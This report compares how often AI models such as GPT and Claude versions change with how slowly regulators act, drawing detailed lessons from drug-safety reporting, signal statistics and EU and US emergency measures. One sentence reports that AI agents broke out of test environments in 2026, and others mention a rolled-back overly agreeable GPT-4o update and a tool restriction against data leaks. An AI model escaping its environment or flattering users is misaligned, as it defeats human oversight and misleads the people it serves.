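# AI Model Updates and Regulatory Response Time: What Drug Safety Regulation Can Teach

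## How quickly AI models change and how slowly regulators act

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep changing those models after release. They retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions, give them new tools and replace them with newer ones. Regulators move more slowly because they have to learn of a harm, gather evidence, hear the company's side and reach a decision that will hold up in court, which can take months or years. By then, few people may still be using the version of the model that the decision covers.

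Drug regulators have faced a related difficulty for decades. A medicine can cause an injury too rare for trials to reveal, and patients keep taking the drug during the time it takes to prove the cause. Regulators therefore require companies to report suspected harms. They also search these reports statistically for early warnings, and can temporarily restrict a product before they have proof. How much of this would help with AI depends on how fast models change and which steps take regulators the most time.

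In this report, an *update* is any change to a deployed model that can alter its behaviour. A *version* is one identifiable state of a model between two updates.

### What can change in a deployed model

A chatbot consists of a model and several layers of software around it, each of which the developer can change separately. The deepest change is to the weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. A company can replace a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did on 10 February 2026 with GPT-5.2 Instant, the quick-answering model in ChatGPT. The new version had a more measured tone. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the update "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

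The system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation to steer the model, and changing it requires no training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record one such change on 22 January, when the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its prompt. Developers also adjust numerical settings, such as how long a model reasons before it answers.

Tools let a model search the web, run code or operate a browser, and a new tool can turn a harmless error into a harmful action. Companies also restrict tools for safety. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic limited the page-fetching tool of its hosted agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) to addresses that had already appeared in the session, because an agent that can open any address can leak data through it (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Filters are separate programs that check requests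 and answers and block some of them. A company can tighten or loosen them without changing the model's weights. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with such filters in June 2026.

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began routing requests automatically, sending some to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model, according to 9to5Mac. As a result, two people using the same product on the same day may be using different versions. The version can also depend on the user's plan. An update on 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6 in ChatGPT less flattering to users applied to people on the free and cheapest plans. Subscribers to two more expensive plans got it only on the substitute model that takes over once they reach their message limit, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the company's notices.

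Outsiders can see little of this. Software developers see the most, because they reach models through an API (an interface for programs) and can often ask for a dated snapshot that stays fixed. When OpenAI switched the name of one of its voice models to a newer snapshot in January 2026, it told developers how to keep the old one. ChatGPT users, by contrast, choose among model names. Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for its current models, but its *System prompts* page describes the published text as one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, so a reader cannot tell which prompt was used in a particular conversation. People outside the company can see only the effects of a change in weights or filters.

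Regulators start from the same public notices and must ask for any further information. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer, journalists asked the European Commission which model versions were available in the EU, and it would not comment (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission may have known, but the public had no official list they could use to match a harm to a model version.

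### Do models change every week?

People often complain that AI models change weekly, and developers' dated notices make it possible to check this. The table covers OpenAI from 6 December 2025 to 24 November 2026, combining its *Changelog* (2026) for software developers with its ChatGPT notices. It lists new general-purpose and coding models separately from announced changes to models already in service. It leaves out image, voice, video, cybersecurity and biology models, changes in price or speed, and optional features. Numbers in brackets are days of the month.

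| Month | New models | Smaller updates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (11) | none |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex (14) | reasoning time (10), system prompt (22) |
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex (5) | reasoning time (3 and 4), tone (10) |
| March | GPT-5.3 Instant (3), GPT-5.4 (5), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17) | image-reading fix (13), tone (16) |
| April | GPT-5.5 (24) | none |
| May | none | new chat snapshot (5), style and tools (28) |
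| June | none | new chat snapshot (24) |
| July | GPT-5.6 family (9) | none |
| August | none | new chat snapshot (6) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | image-reading fix (25) |
| October | GPT-6.1 Terra (26) | new chat snapshot (7), tone (29) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17) | none |

That makes 13 launch dates and 14 smaller updates, or about one change every 13 days. Anthropic also had 13 launch dates between 6 December 2025 and 9 November 2026. Its notes for the period have 94 dated entries, but most concern billing, access keys and administration, so the total doesn't show how often the models changed.

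"Weekly" is therefore too strong for one developer, which releases a new model about every four weeks and announces a change of any size about every two. It is nearly accurate for a regulator that watches several companies at once. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together made six launches and one fix. The longest gap between announced changes in OpenAI's table was 38 days, from 17 March to 24 April, so at least one announced change would have occurred during any longer investigation of the company's models.

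The true number of updates is surely higher, because companies do not have to announce every update or announce it immediately. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings. By mistake, it also shortened it at the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more careful answers. OpenAI corrected the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February, and explained the January change in a notice that day.

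How long a version lasts matters as much as how often a new one appears. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to developers on 24 April 2026 and withdrew it from ChatGPT on 14 October. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and plans to withdraw it from ordinary ChatGPT use on 23 December. Both periods are shorter than six months. When the company withdrew GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued on newer models. Versions last longer in the API, where OpenAI still offers GPT-5.5. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.1 available in its API for exactly a year, until August 2026. A version withdrawn from a consumer product may therefore still be running in other companies' software.

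### Four delays, and what they cost

*Response time* is the number of days from the start of a harm to the moment a regulator's measure takes effect. It is the sum of four delays:

- detecting the harm, which means that somebody notices it and connects it with the model;
- reporting it to an authority that can act;
- deciding what to do;
- putting the measure into effect, for instance by withdrawing a version or switching off a tool.

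A simple estimate shows what the delay costs:

harm during the delay = daily uses × harm rate × days

In a hypothetical case, people use a model 20 million times a day and one use in two million causes a serious harm, which makes ten harms a day. If detection takes 30 days, reporting 15, the decision 120 and carrying out the measure 5, the response takes 170 days, during which 1,700 harms occur. Instant reporting would prevent 150 of them, and halving the decision time would prevent 600. A reformer should look first for the longest delay, which may not be the one the law regulates most closely.

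The harm in this example is also too rare for testing before release to catch reliably. If the company ran 100,000 realistic tests, it would have about a one in twenty chance of seeing the harm at all. The estimate assumes a constant rate, but use may grow and a dangerous trick may spread among users. It also fits harms that happen in a single use better than those that build up over weeks of conversation.

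Now suppose that the company replaces the version on day 90 for unrelated reasons. If the new version lacks the fault, the harm stops at 900, and the measure that arrives on day 170 prevents nothing. If the new version has the same fault, people continue to be hurt at the same rate, but the regulator's evidence is about the old version. The company can reply that the new model is different, and the regulator may have to test again. A slow regulator can therefore let a harm continue too long or reach a sound finding about a version that has already been replaced.

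A late finding can still support a fine, and the prospect of a fine may make a company more careful with its next model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft EU rules would give the Commission five years to fine a model's provider, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Five years is about eleven times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's planned life in ChatGPT. A fine can still be imposed after that long, but regulators have to act sooner to protect the people using the model.

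Developers can act much faster when they find a fault themselves. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content from a new snapshot of its o4-mini model, and the company began a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version, less than a week after deployment. That April it had also reversed an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable. In such cases one organisation holds the usage data, makes the decision and carries it out. A regulator can't do any of this on its own, and each request it has to make to the company adds days.

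In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues published a book on the "pacing problem", the idea that technologies develop faster and faster while legislatures, agencies and courts do not speed up to match. A recent example is the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI law that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and only bought the EU more time. The pacing problem is mostly about making rules. Response time is a narrower problem, since a regulator can be too slow even when the rule it needs is already in force.

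### Who regulates AI models

In the EU the main law is the AI Act, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later, on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That is quick for a new authority, but a request for information is only the first step towards a decision. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and staffing of its enforcement, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter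 #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The United States has no single federal regulator for AI models. States do much of the work, and their attorneys general can sue companies under consumer-protection law and state AI statutes. California, for example, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and its attorney general enforces this requirement.

The federal government can still act abruptly by other routes. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government invoked national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. Anthropic had launched both models on 9 June and restored access on 1 July, so the order must have come within days of the launch. A government can evidently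 act faster than the release cycle when it has a power that does not require a full investigation first.

Drug regulators have routine procedures for acting that quickly. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report *adverse events*, harms that follow the use of a drug whether or not the drug caused them. The regulator's staff search these reports for a *signal*, information that suggests a new or changed link between a drug and a harm strongly enough to deserve investigation. If the possible harm is serious, the regulator can impose an *interim measure*, a binding temporary restriction such as a suspension of sales, before it completes its full assessment. Its final finding then confirms, changes or lifts the restriction. In the illustrative case above, an interim measure on day 60 would have stopped the harm at 600, a month before the company replaced the version, even if the final finding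 had still taken until day 170.

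## How drug regulators detect a safety problem

To restrict a product on day 60, a regulator has to know about the harm before then. Drug regulators receive millions of reports of suspected harm a year, too many for staff to study one by one, so they first use statistical tests to find combinations of drug and harm that are reported more often than expected. Experts discard most of these combinations, and a committee assesses the few that remain.

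### From one patient to a database

Suppose a woman starts a new medicine and is hospitalized with liver failure five weeks later. Her doctor suspects the drug, though a virus could also be the cause. The doctor can report the case without establishing which it was. A report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction, according to *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022), a paper by two US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials on automating pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for safety.

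In the United States, the doctor can report the case to the FDA or to the manufacturer. Under the federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR), the manufacturer has 15 calendar days after learning of the case to report any event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it or mentions only something milder. For example, death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label warns only of raised liver enzymes. The manufacturer must also investigate, and it has another 15 days to report anything new it learns.

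Companies report all other events to the FDA more slowly. They send them in quarterly batches for three years after a drug's approval and once a year after that, with 60 days after each annual cut-off to file. A case that reaches the company just after one annual cut-off can therefore take 14 months to reach the FDA. This delay is a weakness if a side effect already on the label becomes more common, because each new case counts as expected and is held for the next batch.

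For clinical trials, the eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (an IND is an investigational new drug) requires the sponsor, the company or institution running the trial, to report an unexpected suspected reaction within 7 days if it is fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days if it is otherwise serious. In ordinary use of a medicine on sale, the deadline is 15 days even for a death. Trial reports also require more evidence than reports on medicines on sale, since an event has to be reported only if there is some sign that the drug caused it. One case is enough if the event is rare and typical of drug injury, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. If the patients' own disease often causes the event, the sponsor has to show that it occurs more often among those taking the drug.

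EU law gives companies 15 days to report every serious suspected reaction, expected or not, and 90 days to report non-serious ones that occur in the EU. The reports go to EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs. According to EUPATI's *EudraVigilance*, a guide from a patient-education body, patients and doctors can report either to the company or to their national authority, which forwards the case electronically. National authorities have the same deadlines as companies.

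A US report includes the dose, the dates of treatment, other medicines and the lot number, which is a drug's closest equivalent to a version number. It also records whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when they resumed it. By law, sending a report is not an admission that the drug caused the problem, which removes one reason for a company to keep quiet. A company that fails to report can lose its approval to sell the drug.

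The FDA used to call its database of these cases FAERS, and much of the research still uses that name. On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved the data to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The platform also replaced the separate US databases for vaccines and for animal drugs, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA planned for AEMS to have real-time reports on all FDA-regulated products by the end of May.

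The FDA received 780,000 reports in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*. EudraVigilance received 1.77 million in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies sent 86% of the EudraVigilance reports, and only about 6% came originally from patients.

### Finding the combinations that stand out

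A pile of reports cannot reveal how risky a drug is, because people who take a medicine without trouble don't write in. The usual way round this is to compare reports with other reports. *Disproportionality analysis* tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. It needs four numbers, here for an invented drug and liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
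|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 98,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/1,000) / (500/99,000) ≈ 3.96

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports on this drug and about 0.5% of the reports on the rest. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = ad/bc = (20 × 98,500) / (980 × 500) ≈ 4.02

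The two results are close because liver failure is uncommon in both rows. The same arithmetic would apply if the rows were versions of an AI model.

In 2001 the statistician Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed a threshold that researchers still use: at least three reports, a PRR of 2 or more, and a chi-squared value of 4 or more, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. For the ROR, analysts usually want the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 1, and often require at least three reports. The invented drug easily passes both tests, with a chi-squared value of about 40 and a confidence interval for the ROR of 2.6 to 6.3.

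The ratio of observed to expected reports can mislead when there are few reports. If a database contains one report of a harm where 0.1 would be expected from the database as a whole, the ratio is an alarming 10, but the report may be a coincidence. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of kinds of harm will contain many such coincidences. Bayesian methods therefore start by assuming that the drug and the harm are unrelated, and move the estimate away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. One such measure, the information component, in effect adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. This reduces the ratio of 10 to 1.5/0.6, or 2.5. The invented drug has 20 reports against an expected 5.2, so its ratio falls only slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6.

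The information component is the logarithm of this adjusted ratio, so zero means no association. The usual threshold is a 95% interval entirely above zero. For the EBGM, another Bayesian measure, a common threshold is a lower limit of at least 2.

Researchers often run several measures together. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis and cross-database consistency assessment of resmetirom-related adverse events* (Zhong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied the PRR, the ROR and both Bayesian measures to a liver drug and counted a signal as robust only if it passed all four tests. But all four use the same table, so if the reports are skewed, all four tests will give the same wrong answer. A second database is a better check. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 years of US reports on the acne drug with European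 ones. Even this evidence is not wholly independent, because nearly two thirds of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025 came from outside Europe, and some of those cases are presumably in the US database too.

### How the counts go wrong

The database does not record how many people take the drug, so the 20 reports might come from ten thousand patients or ten million. Because this denominator is missing, a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples anyone's risk.

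Most harms never reach a database. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that typically about 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. This underreporting distorts the ratios because the fraction missed varies by drug and by harm, which changes the shares being compared. For example, a doctor is more likely to report a strange rash after a new drug than a heart attack in a 75-year-old man, because a heart attack at that age is not surprising.

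Duplicate reports have the opposite effect and can inflate the PRR. The patient, the hospital and the manufacturer may each report the same liver failure. If 10 of the 20 reports on the invented drug were copies, its PRR would fall from 3.96 to exactly 2, the threshold. Companies have also created duplicates while trying to improve existing records. They downloaded cases from EudraVigilance, tidied them up and submitted the edited versions with no new information, according to Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*. In 2025 EMA staff assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates.

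Publicity can do more damage than either. If a newspaper links the drug to liver failure and doctors start reporting three times as many of the cases they see, the 20 reports become 60 and the PRR rises above 11, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. A scare about a different product has the opposite effect. Adding 2,000 reports of liver failure on another medicine to the bottom row lowers the invented drug's PRR to 0.8, and the signal disappears. Statisticians call this masking, and an EMA working group has studied how much masking the surge of reports during the COVID-19 pandemic caused.

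The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (2026) warns that a disproportionality estimate "reflects the reporting process as much as the drug itself". EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* likewise allows staff to ignore a drug-event combination that passes the statistical test or pursue one that fails it.

### Health records as a second source

Health records can supply the missing denominator, because they also cover people who took a drug and came to no harm. The FDA searches insurance claims and electronic health records through its Sentinel system. Insurers and hospitals keep their own data, run the FDA's queries and send back the totals. If 30 of 100,000 patients on a new drug have liver failure, against 10 of 100,000 similar patients on an older one, the FDA can estimate that the new drug triples the risk, even if no doctor suspected the drug.

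The method can detect a rare harm only after enough people have used the drug, claims take time to arrive, and billing codes leave out much of what doctors write down. Software that reads the written notes can recover some of the missing information. A review by Golder et al. found that such tools had uncovered safety signals that the coded data alone would have missed.

Sentinel has not replaced individual reports, and the FDA's *2022 Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology (OSE) Annual Report* describes using both, along with other sources. Meera Dhodapkar of Yale and colleagues studied the signals that the FDA had found in its database of reports from 2008 to 2019 and looked for outside evidence to support the actions it took in response. RAPS reported that published studies supported only about a third of the actions and that no public Sentinel assessment corroborated any of them. The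 researchers concluded that the FDA either relies on evidence it does not publish or should evaluate signals more thoroughly. Another possibility is that reports are sometimes enough. In 2009, before Sentinel was fully running, about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions relied on reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*.

### How the EU's safety committee assesses a signal

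In the EU, staff at the EMA and the national authorities screen the EudraVigilance database using summaries that list the reactions reported for each active substance. The database produced 14,555 of these summaries in 2025, covering 2,799 substances. Just over half were monthly and the rest came every three or six months, so it can be some time before anyone sees a new pattern.

Whoever spots a possible signal must first validate it by reading the case reports. The reviewer checks whether the product information already covers the harm, removes duplicates, and looks for patients who fell ill soon after starting the drug, recovered when they stopped, and whose illness had no other obvious cause. A higher risk at higher doses and a plausible biological mechanism also strengthen the evidence.

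The member state or committee member responsible for a drug decides whether a validated signal warrants a full examination by the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which meets roughly monthly. PRAC then ranks the signals it receives, considering how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug, and what would happen to patients who stopped. The last factor can outweigh the others, since a dangerous medicine may be the only treatment for a fatal disease.

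The usual timetable comes from the guideline and from EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026):

| Step | Who acts | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a validated signal | responsible member state or PRAC member | up to 30 days |
| Supply further data | company | 2 months |
| Assess the data | PRAC | 60 days |
| Publish the recommendation | EMA | within a month |
| Apply to change the product information | company | 2 to 3 months in a 2018 example |

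Together, these steps take eight or nine months, longer than GPT-5.6 Sol is planned to stay in ChatGPT. That total excludes the time before detection, the wait for a meeting and any second round of questions. PRAC can finish sooner if it needs nothing more from the company, and urgent cases follow a separate procedure. A company that identifies an urgent safety issue must notify the authorities within three working days. The authorities can issue an alert before PRAC's next meeting and restrict the medicine before the assessment is complete.

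Few suspected safety problems reach PRAC. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They closed 894 without validating them, kept monitoring 99, and were still reviewing 175 at the end of the year. They sent only 33, or 2.7%, to PRAC. National authorities contributed another 27, bringing the committee's total to 60.

Of those 60, PRAC had dealt with 39 by the end of the year. It recommended changing the product information in 26 cases and found routine monitoring sufficient in 12. The remaining case led to a formal review of a chikungunya vaccine, after some elderly people needed hospital care following vaccination. The changes to product information ranged from new advice on clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells, to a note that the cancer drug afatinib can make eyelashes grow.

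Companies have contributed less to this process than one might expect given their resources. From 2018 to 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which some companies had to search EudraVigilance themselves and notify regulators of what they found. They sent 61 notifications, of which regulators accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one. These numbers understate what the companies noticed, because they could also put a signal in a periodic report or apply to change the label. Still, the EU ended the pilot and dropped the requirement to send these notifications.

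*Evaluation of Safety Signal Management in Europe* (Serdarevic, Karimi and Verhamme) reviewed 88 PRAC meeting reports from 2016 to 2024 to find out who detects safety signals. It attributed 14% of 528 new signals to the EMA and 23% to national authorities. The other 63% came from either companies or unspecified sources, which the paper grouped together, so the companies' share is unknown. Companies demonstrably forward cases well, but the pilot suggests that regulators should not rely on them to do the analysis too.

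### How long it takes, and how many signals hold up

Confirmation rates depend heavily on the stage at which counting starts. The EMA's 2.7% is a share of raw suspicions, whereas the FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals after its staff have discarded the weak ones. Dhodapkar and colleagues followed 603 of these listed signals and found that the FDA had resolved 68.5% by December 2021. Of the resolved signals, 78% led to regulatory action, according to HealthDay (2022), which is a little over half of all 603. About a third of the 603 were still open, although the newest had been on the list for about two years.

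Citeline reported that in PRAC's first six years, starting in 2012, the EU system assessed 26,000 potential signals and the committee issued 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes. We should expect a low yield from a system designed to miss as little as possible, but someone has to pay for reviewing the many signals that lead to no action.

Delays are harder to measure, because nobody records when a harm became discoverable. One approach is to count from the first report. Across more than 10,000 signals, a median of nine years passed between the first report in the World Health Organization's global database and the year the signal was communicated. That is a long time, even though it overstates the avoidable delay, since a first report may be a coincidence and no regulator could act on it alone.

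*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* takes a closer look at six pairs of drug and reaction in the FDA's data. For three reactions that the label already mentioned when the drug went on sale, a statistical signal appeared after 2 to 10 months. For three that nobody had listed, it took 19 to 44 months. The study's dates also show when the FDA responded to the unlisted ones:

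| Drug and harm | First FDA advisory, months after US release | Label change, months after US release |
|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin (antibiotic), severe liver injury | 21 | 26 |
| Varenicline (for quitting smoking), suicidal behaviour | 20 | 22 |
| Exenatide (for diabetes), pancreatitis | 30 | 33 |

Label changes followed the FDA's first warning within two to five months, and nearly all the delay came before that warning. The slowest statistical signal, at 44 months, came later than any of the label changes, so for at least one drug and one measure, the FDA acted before the numbers crossed the threshold. Someone must have found the problem earlier from individual cases or other evidence.

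The study also estimated the effect of faster reporting. Rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle. The PRR first signalled this in early 2004, five to seven months after the drug's US release. If every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction, the signal would have appeared four to seven months sooner, in the first weeks of sales. Six pairs are too few to support a general rule, and people were already watching for rhabdomyolysis. But the result does show a gap in the legal deadline. The 15 days begin when the company hears of the case, so they do not include the time a patient takes to see a doctor or the time the doctor takes to decide whether to report the reaction.

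### What automation could speed up

The EMA is replacing its screening software. The first parts, PV Signal and PV Reports, went live in December 2025 for its own staff and a few national authorities. The agency expected to add functions during 2026 and to extend the system to every national authority. PV Signal generates the summaries of reactions for each substance and is a step towards automated screening across the EU.

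The agency's work with AI is more tentative. Its 2025 report lists pilots for reviewing the medical literature, building a reference set of known reactions and judging individual cases automatically. Members of the working group behind the pilots favoured trying out each tool, then validating it, before putting it into use. In the United States, the FDA lists AI tools for AEMS that convert reports to digital form and remove personal details. These tools save clerical work but are not used to decide what counts as a signal.

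Earlier attempts to go further had mixed results. Ball and Dal Pan collected scores on a scale where 1 means that the software finds every relevant item and raises no false alarms. One set of tools scored up to 0.91 at identifying the occupation of the person reporting, but as low as 0.36 at finding the sentences that describe the harm. An FDA system for recognising severe allergic reactions after a flu vaccine scored 0.76. The two officials concluded in 2022 that a human had to check the output. Those tools predate today's language models, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. The officials also warned that an agency has to validate such a system again each time it is retrained. That warning still applies, so a drug regulator that relies on AI has to manage updates to its own systems.

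Software could screen the database every day instead of every month and sort out duplicates as they arrive, which would cut weeks from detection. It would not make doctors report problems, and companies would still have two months to answer PRAC's questions unless the committee set a shorter deadline.

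## How drug regulators act before the cause is proved

A drug regulator that finds a serious signal can act before the usual assessment, which takes eight or nine months, is finished. In rough order from mildest to strongest, it can warn the public, change the label, limit who may take the drug, halt clinical trials, suspend sales or withdraw the drug. Regulators can take most of these measures before anyone has proved that the drug caused the harm.

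### Warnings and label changes

A safety communication is advice to doctors and patients. The FDA or the EMA can issue one based on a few reports, as soon as its staff agree on the text. The company has no right to a hearing first. The advice stands until the agency replaces it. It has no legal force, but doctors and pharmacies usually follow it.

Label changes are binding, and the new wording has no expiry date. When the FDA learns of a new risk that it thinks belongs on a label, the company has 30 days under US law to propose wording or explain why the label should stay as it is. Talks follow for up to 30 days, or longer if the FDA extends them. If they fail, the agency can order the change and the company can appeal. The FDA can shorten these deadlines to protect the public.

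Drug companies normally need the FDA's approval before they change a label, but the "changes being effected" rule (21 CFR 314.70) lets them add or strengthen a warning as soon as the agency receives their application. The company must have new information that gives reasonable evidence of a causal link, but it doesn't need proof. The FDA reviews the change afterwards and can reject it.

The rule also limits how companies can defend a weak warning in court. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after an injection of Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, and sued its maker, Wyeth, over the weakness of its warning. Wyeth argued that it could not have changed the label without the FDA's approval. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected that defence because the rule had allowed the company to strengthen the warning by itself. Makers of generic drugs can't use the rule, since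 their labels must match the original's.

The EU equivalent is the urgent safety restriction, which can also limit who takes the drug. A company that sees a risk to public health tells the authorities what it is changing, and if they do not object within 24 hours, the restriction stands. The company then has 15 days to file a formal application. The authorities can also impose such a restriction themselves.

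### Clinical holds

A clinical hold stops all or part of a trial. The head of the responsible FDA division can order one by telephone. Under the federal rule (21 CFR 312.42), the FDA can impose a hold if participants face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk.

Before putting a trial on hold, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless participants are in immediate and serious danger. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and once the sponsor has responded to every point, it has 30 days to answer. The hold has no time limit. This is harsh on the company, but a trial involves relatively few people and a treatment whose benefit is still unknown.

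### The EU's urgent procedures

Stopping a medicine already on sale is harder, particularly when 27 countries share the market. Benfluorex, a French diabetes drug that many doctors prescribed for weight loss, damaged heart valves. Sales ended in Spain and Italy years before France stopped them in 2009. Estimates of deaths in France range from about 500 to 2,000. EU lawmakers tightened the rules in 2012. Recent incidents had shown the need for "an automatic procedure at Union level", according to a recital to the new law reproduced by EU Monitor.

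The resulting procedure is set out in Articles 107i to 107k of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). It starts whenever a national authority or the Commission considers suspending a medicine on safety grounds, or when the company stops selling the medicine because of a safety concern. A firm therefore cannot avoid a review by quietly leaving one country. If other products share the problem, the EMA must extend the review to them.

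A national authority that considers the danger urgent can immediately suspend the medicine on its own territory. It must give its reasons to the Commission, the EMA and the other member states by the next working day, and its suspension lasts until the EU reaches a final decision. At any stage, the Commission can also ask every country concerned to take temporary measures.

PRAC, the EMA's safety committee, then has 60 days to make a recommendation, and a second committee has 30 days to consider it. Both can agree to go faster. According to the EMA's *Questions and answers* on the procedure, the time limit for sending in data should not exceed 20 days, a third of the usual two months. Companies can comment in writing, but they can't start the procedure or opt out of it. PRAC may also hold a public hearing if there is time.

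For medicines that hold only an EU-wide authorisation, the Commission uses Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004 instead. It asks the EMA for an assessment and can impose temporary measures across the EU while it waits. Here too, a country can suspend use on its own territory first. The Commission must then open a review immediately if none is under way, according to EMA's *Questions and answers* on Article 20.

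These articles will soon cease to apply. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that a new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December 2026, with most provisions applying from December 2028.

### Suspension and withdrawal in the United States

US law allows the health secretary to suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health". The company gets an expedited hearing, but only after the suspension. Secretaries have hardly ever used this power. In the best-known case, in 1977, Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Even then, doctors had 90 days to move their patients to other treatments.

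A different rule, 21 CFR 601.6, sets a lower threshold for suspending the licences of vaccines and other biological products. The FDA needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a reason for revoking the licence exists and that it creates a danger to health. The FDA's own officials can make the decision, and the rule does not directly provide for a hearing, according to the law firm analysis *Vaccine Suspension* (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

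Withdrawal is permanent, and the company can demand a full hearing first. Sales may continue in the meantime unless the FDA suspends the product. In October 2020 the FDA proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit. The drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause, April 2021

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. In March, European regulators investigated unusual blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology, so American officials knew what to look for.

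On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low platelet counts, 6 to 13 days after vaccination. One of them had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, or about 1.1 million for each reported case. The agencies also acted quickly because doctors often treat clots with heparin, which could make this condition worse, and they needed to be warned.

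The pause was only advice, but states and pharmacies followed it. On 14 April the CDC's outside advisers met and put off a decision because they wanted more data. By their next meeting, on 23 April, staff had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, and three deaths. Cases had more than doubled, while doses had grown by less than a fifth, to about 8 million. The pause probably helped bring cases to light, since doctors learned from it which symptoms to look for and report.

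The advisers now had enough to weigh the risk for each age group. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women under 50 would cause about 7 cases of the clotting disorder and prevent 297 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from COVID-19. The balance was far better for older women. The advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination. The two agencies ended the pause that evening and added a warning about the clots.

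The FDA took a stricter measure a year later. By March 2022 it had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and that May it limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one. In June 2023 it revoked the authorisation at the company's request.

### Ixchiq in the United States and the EU

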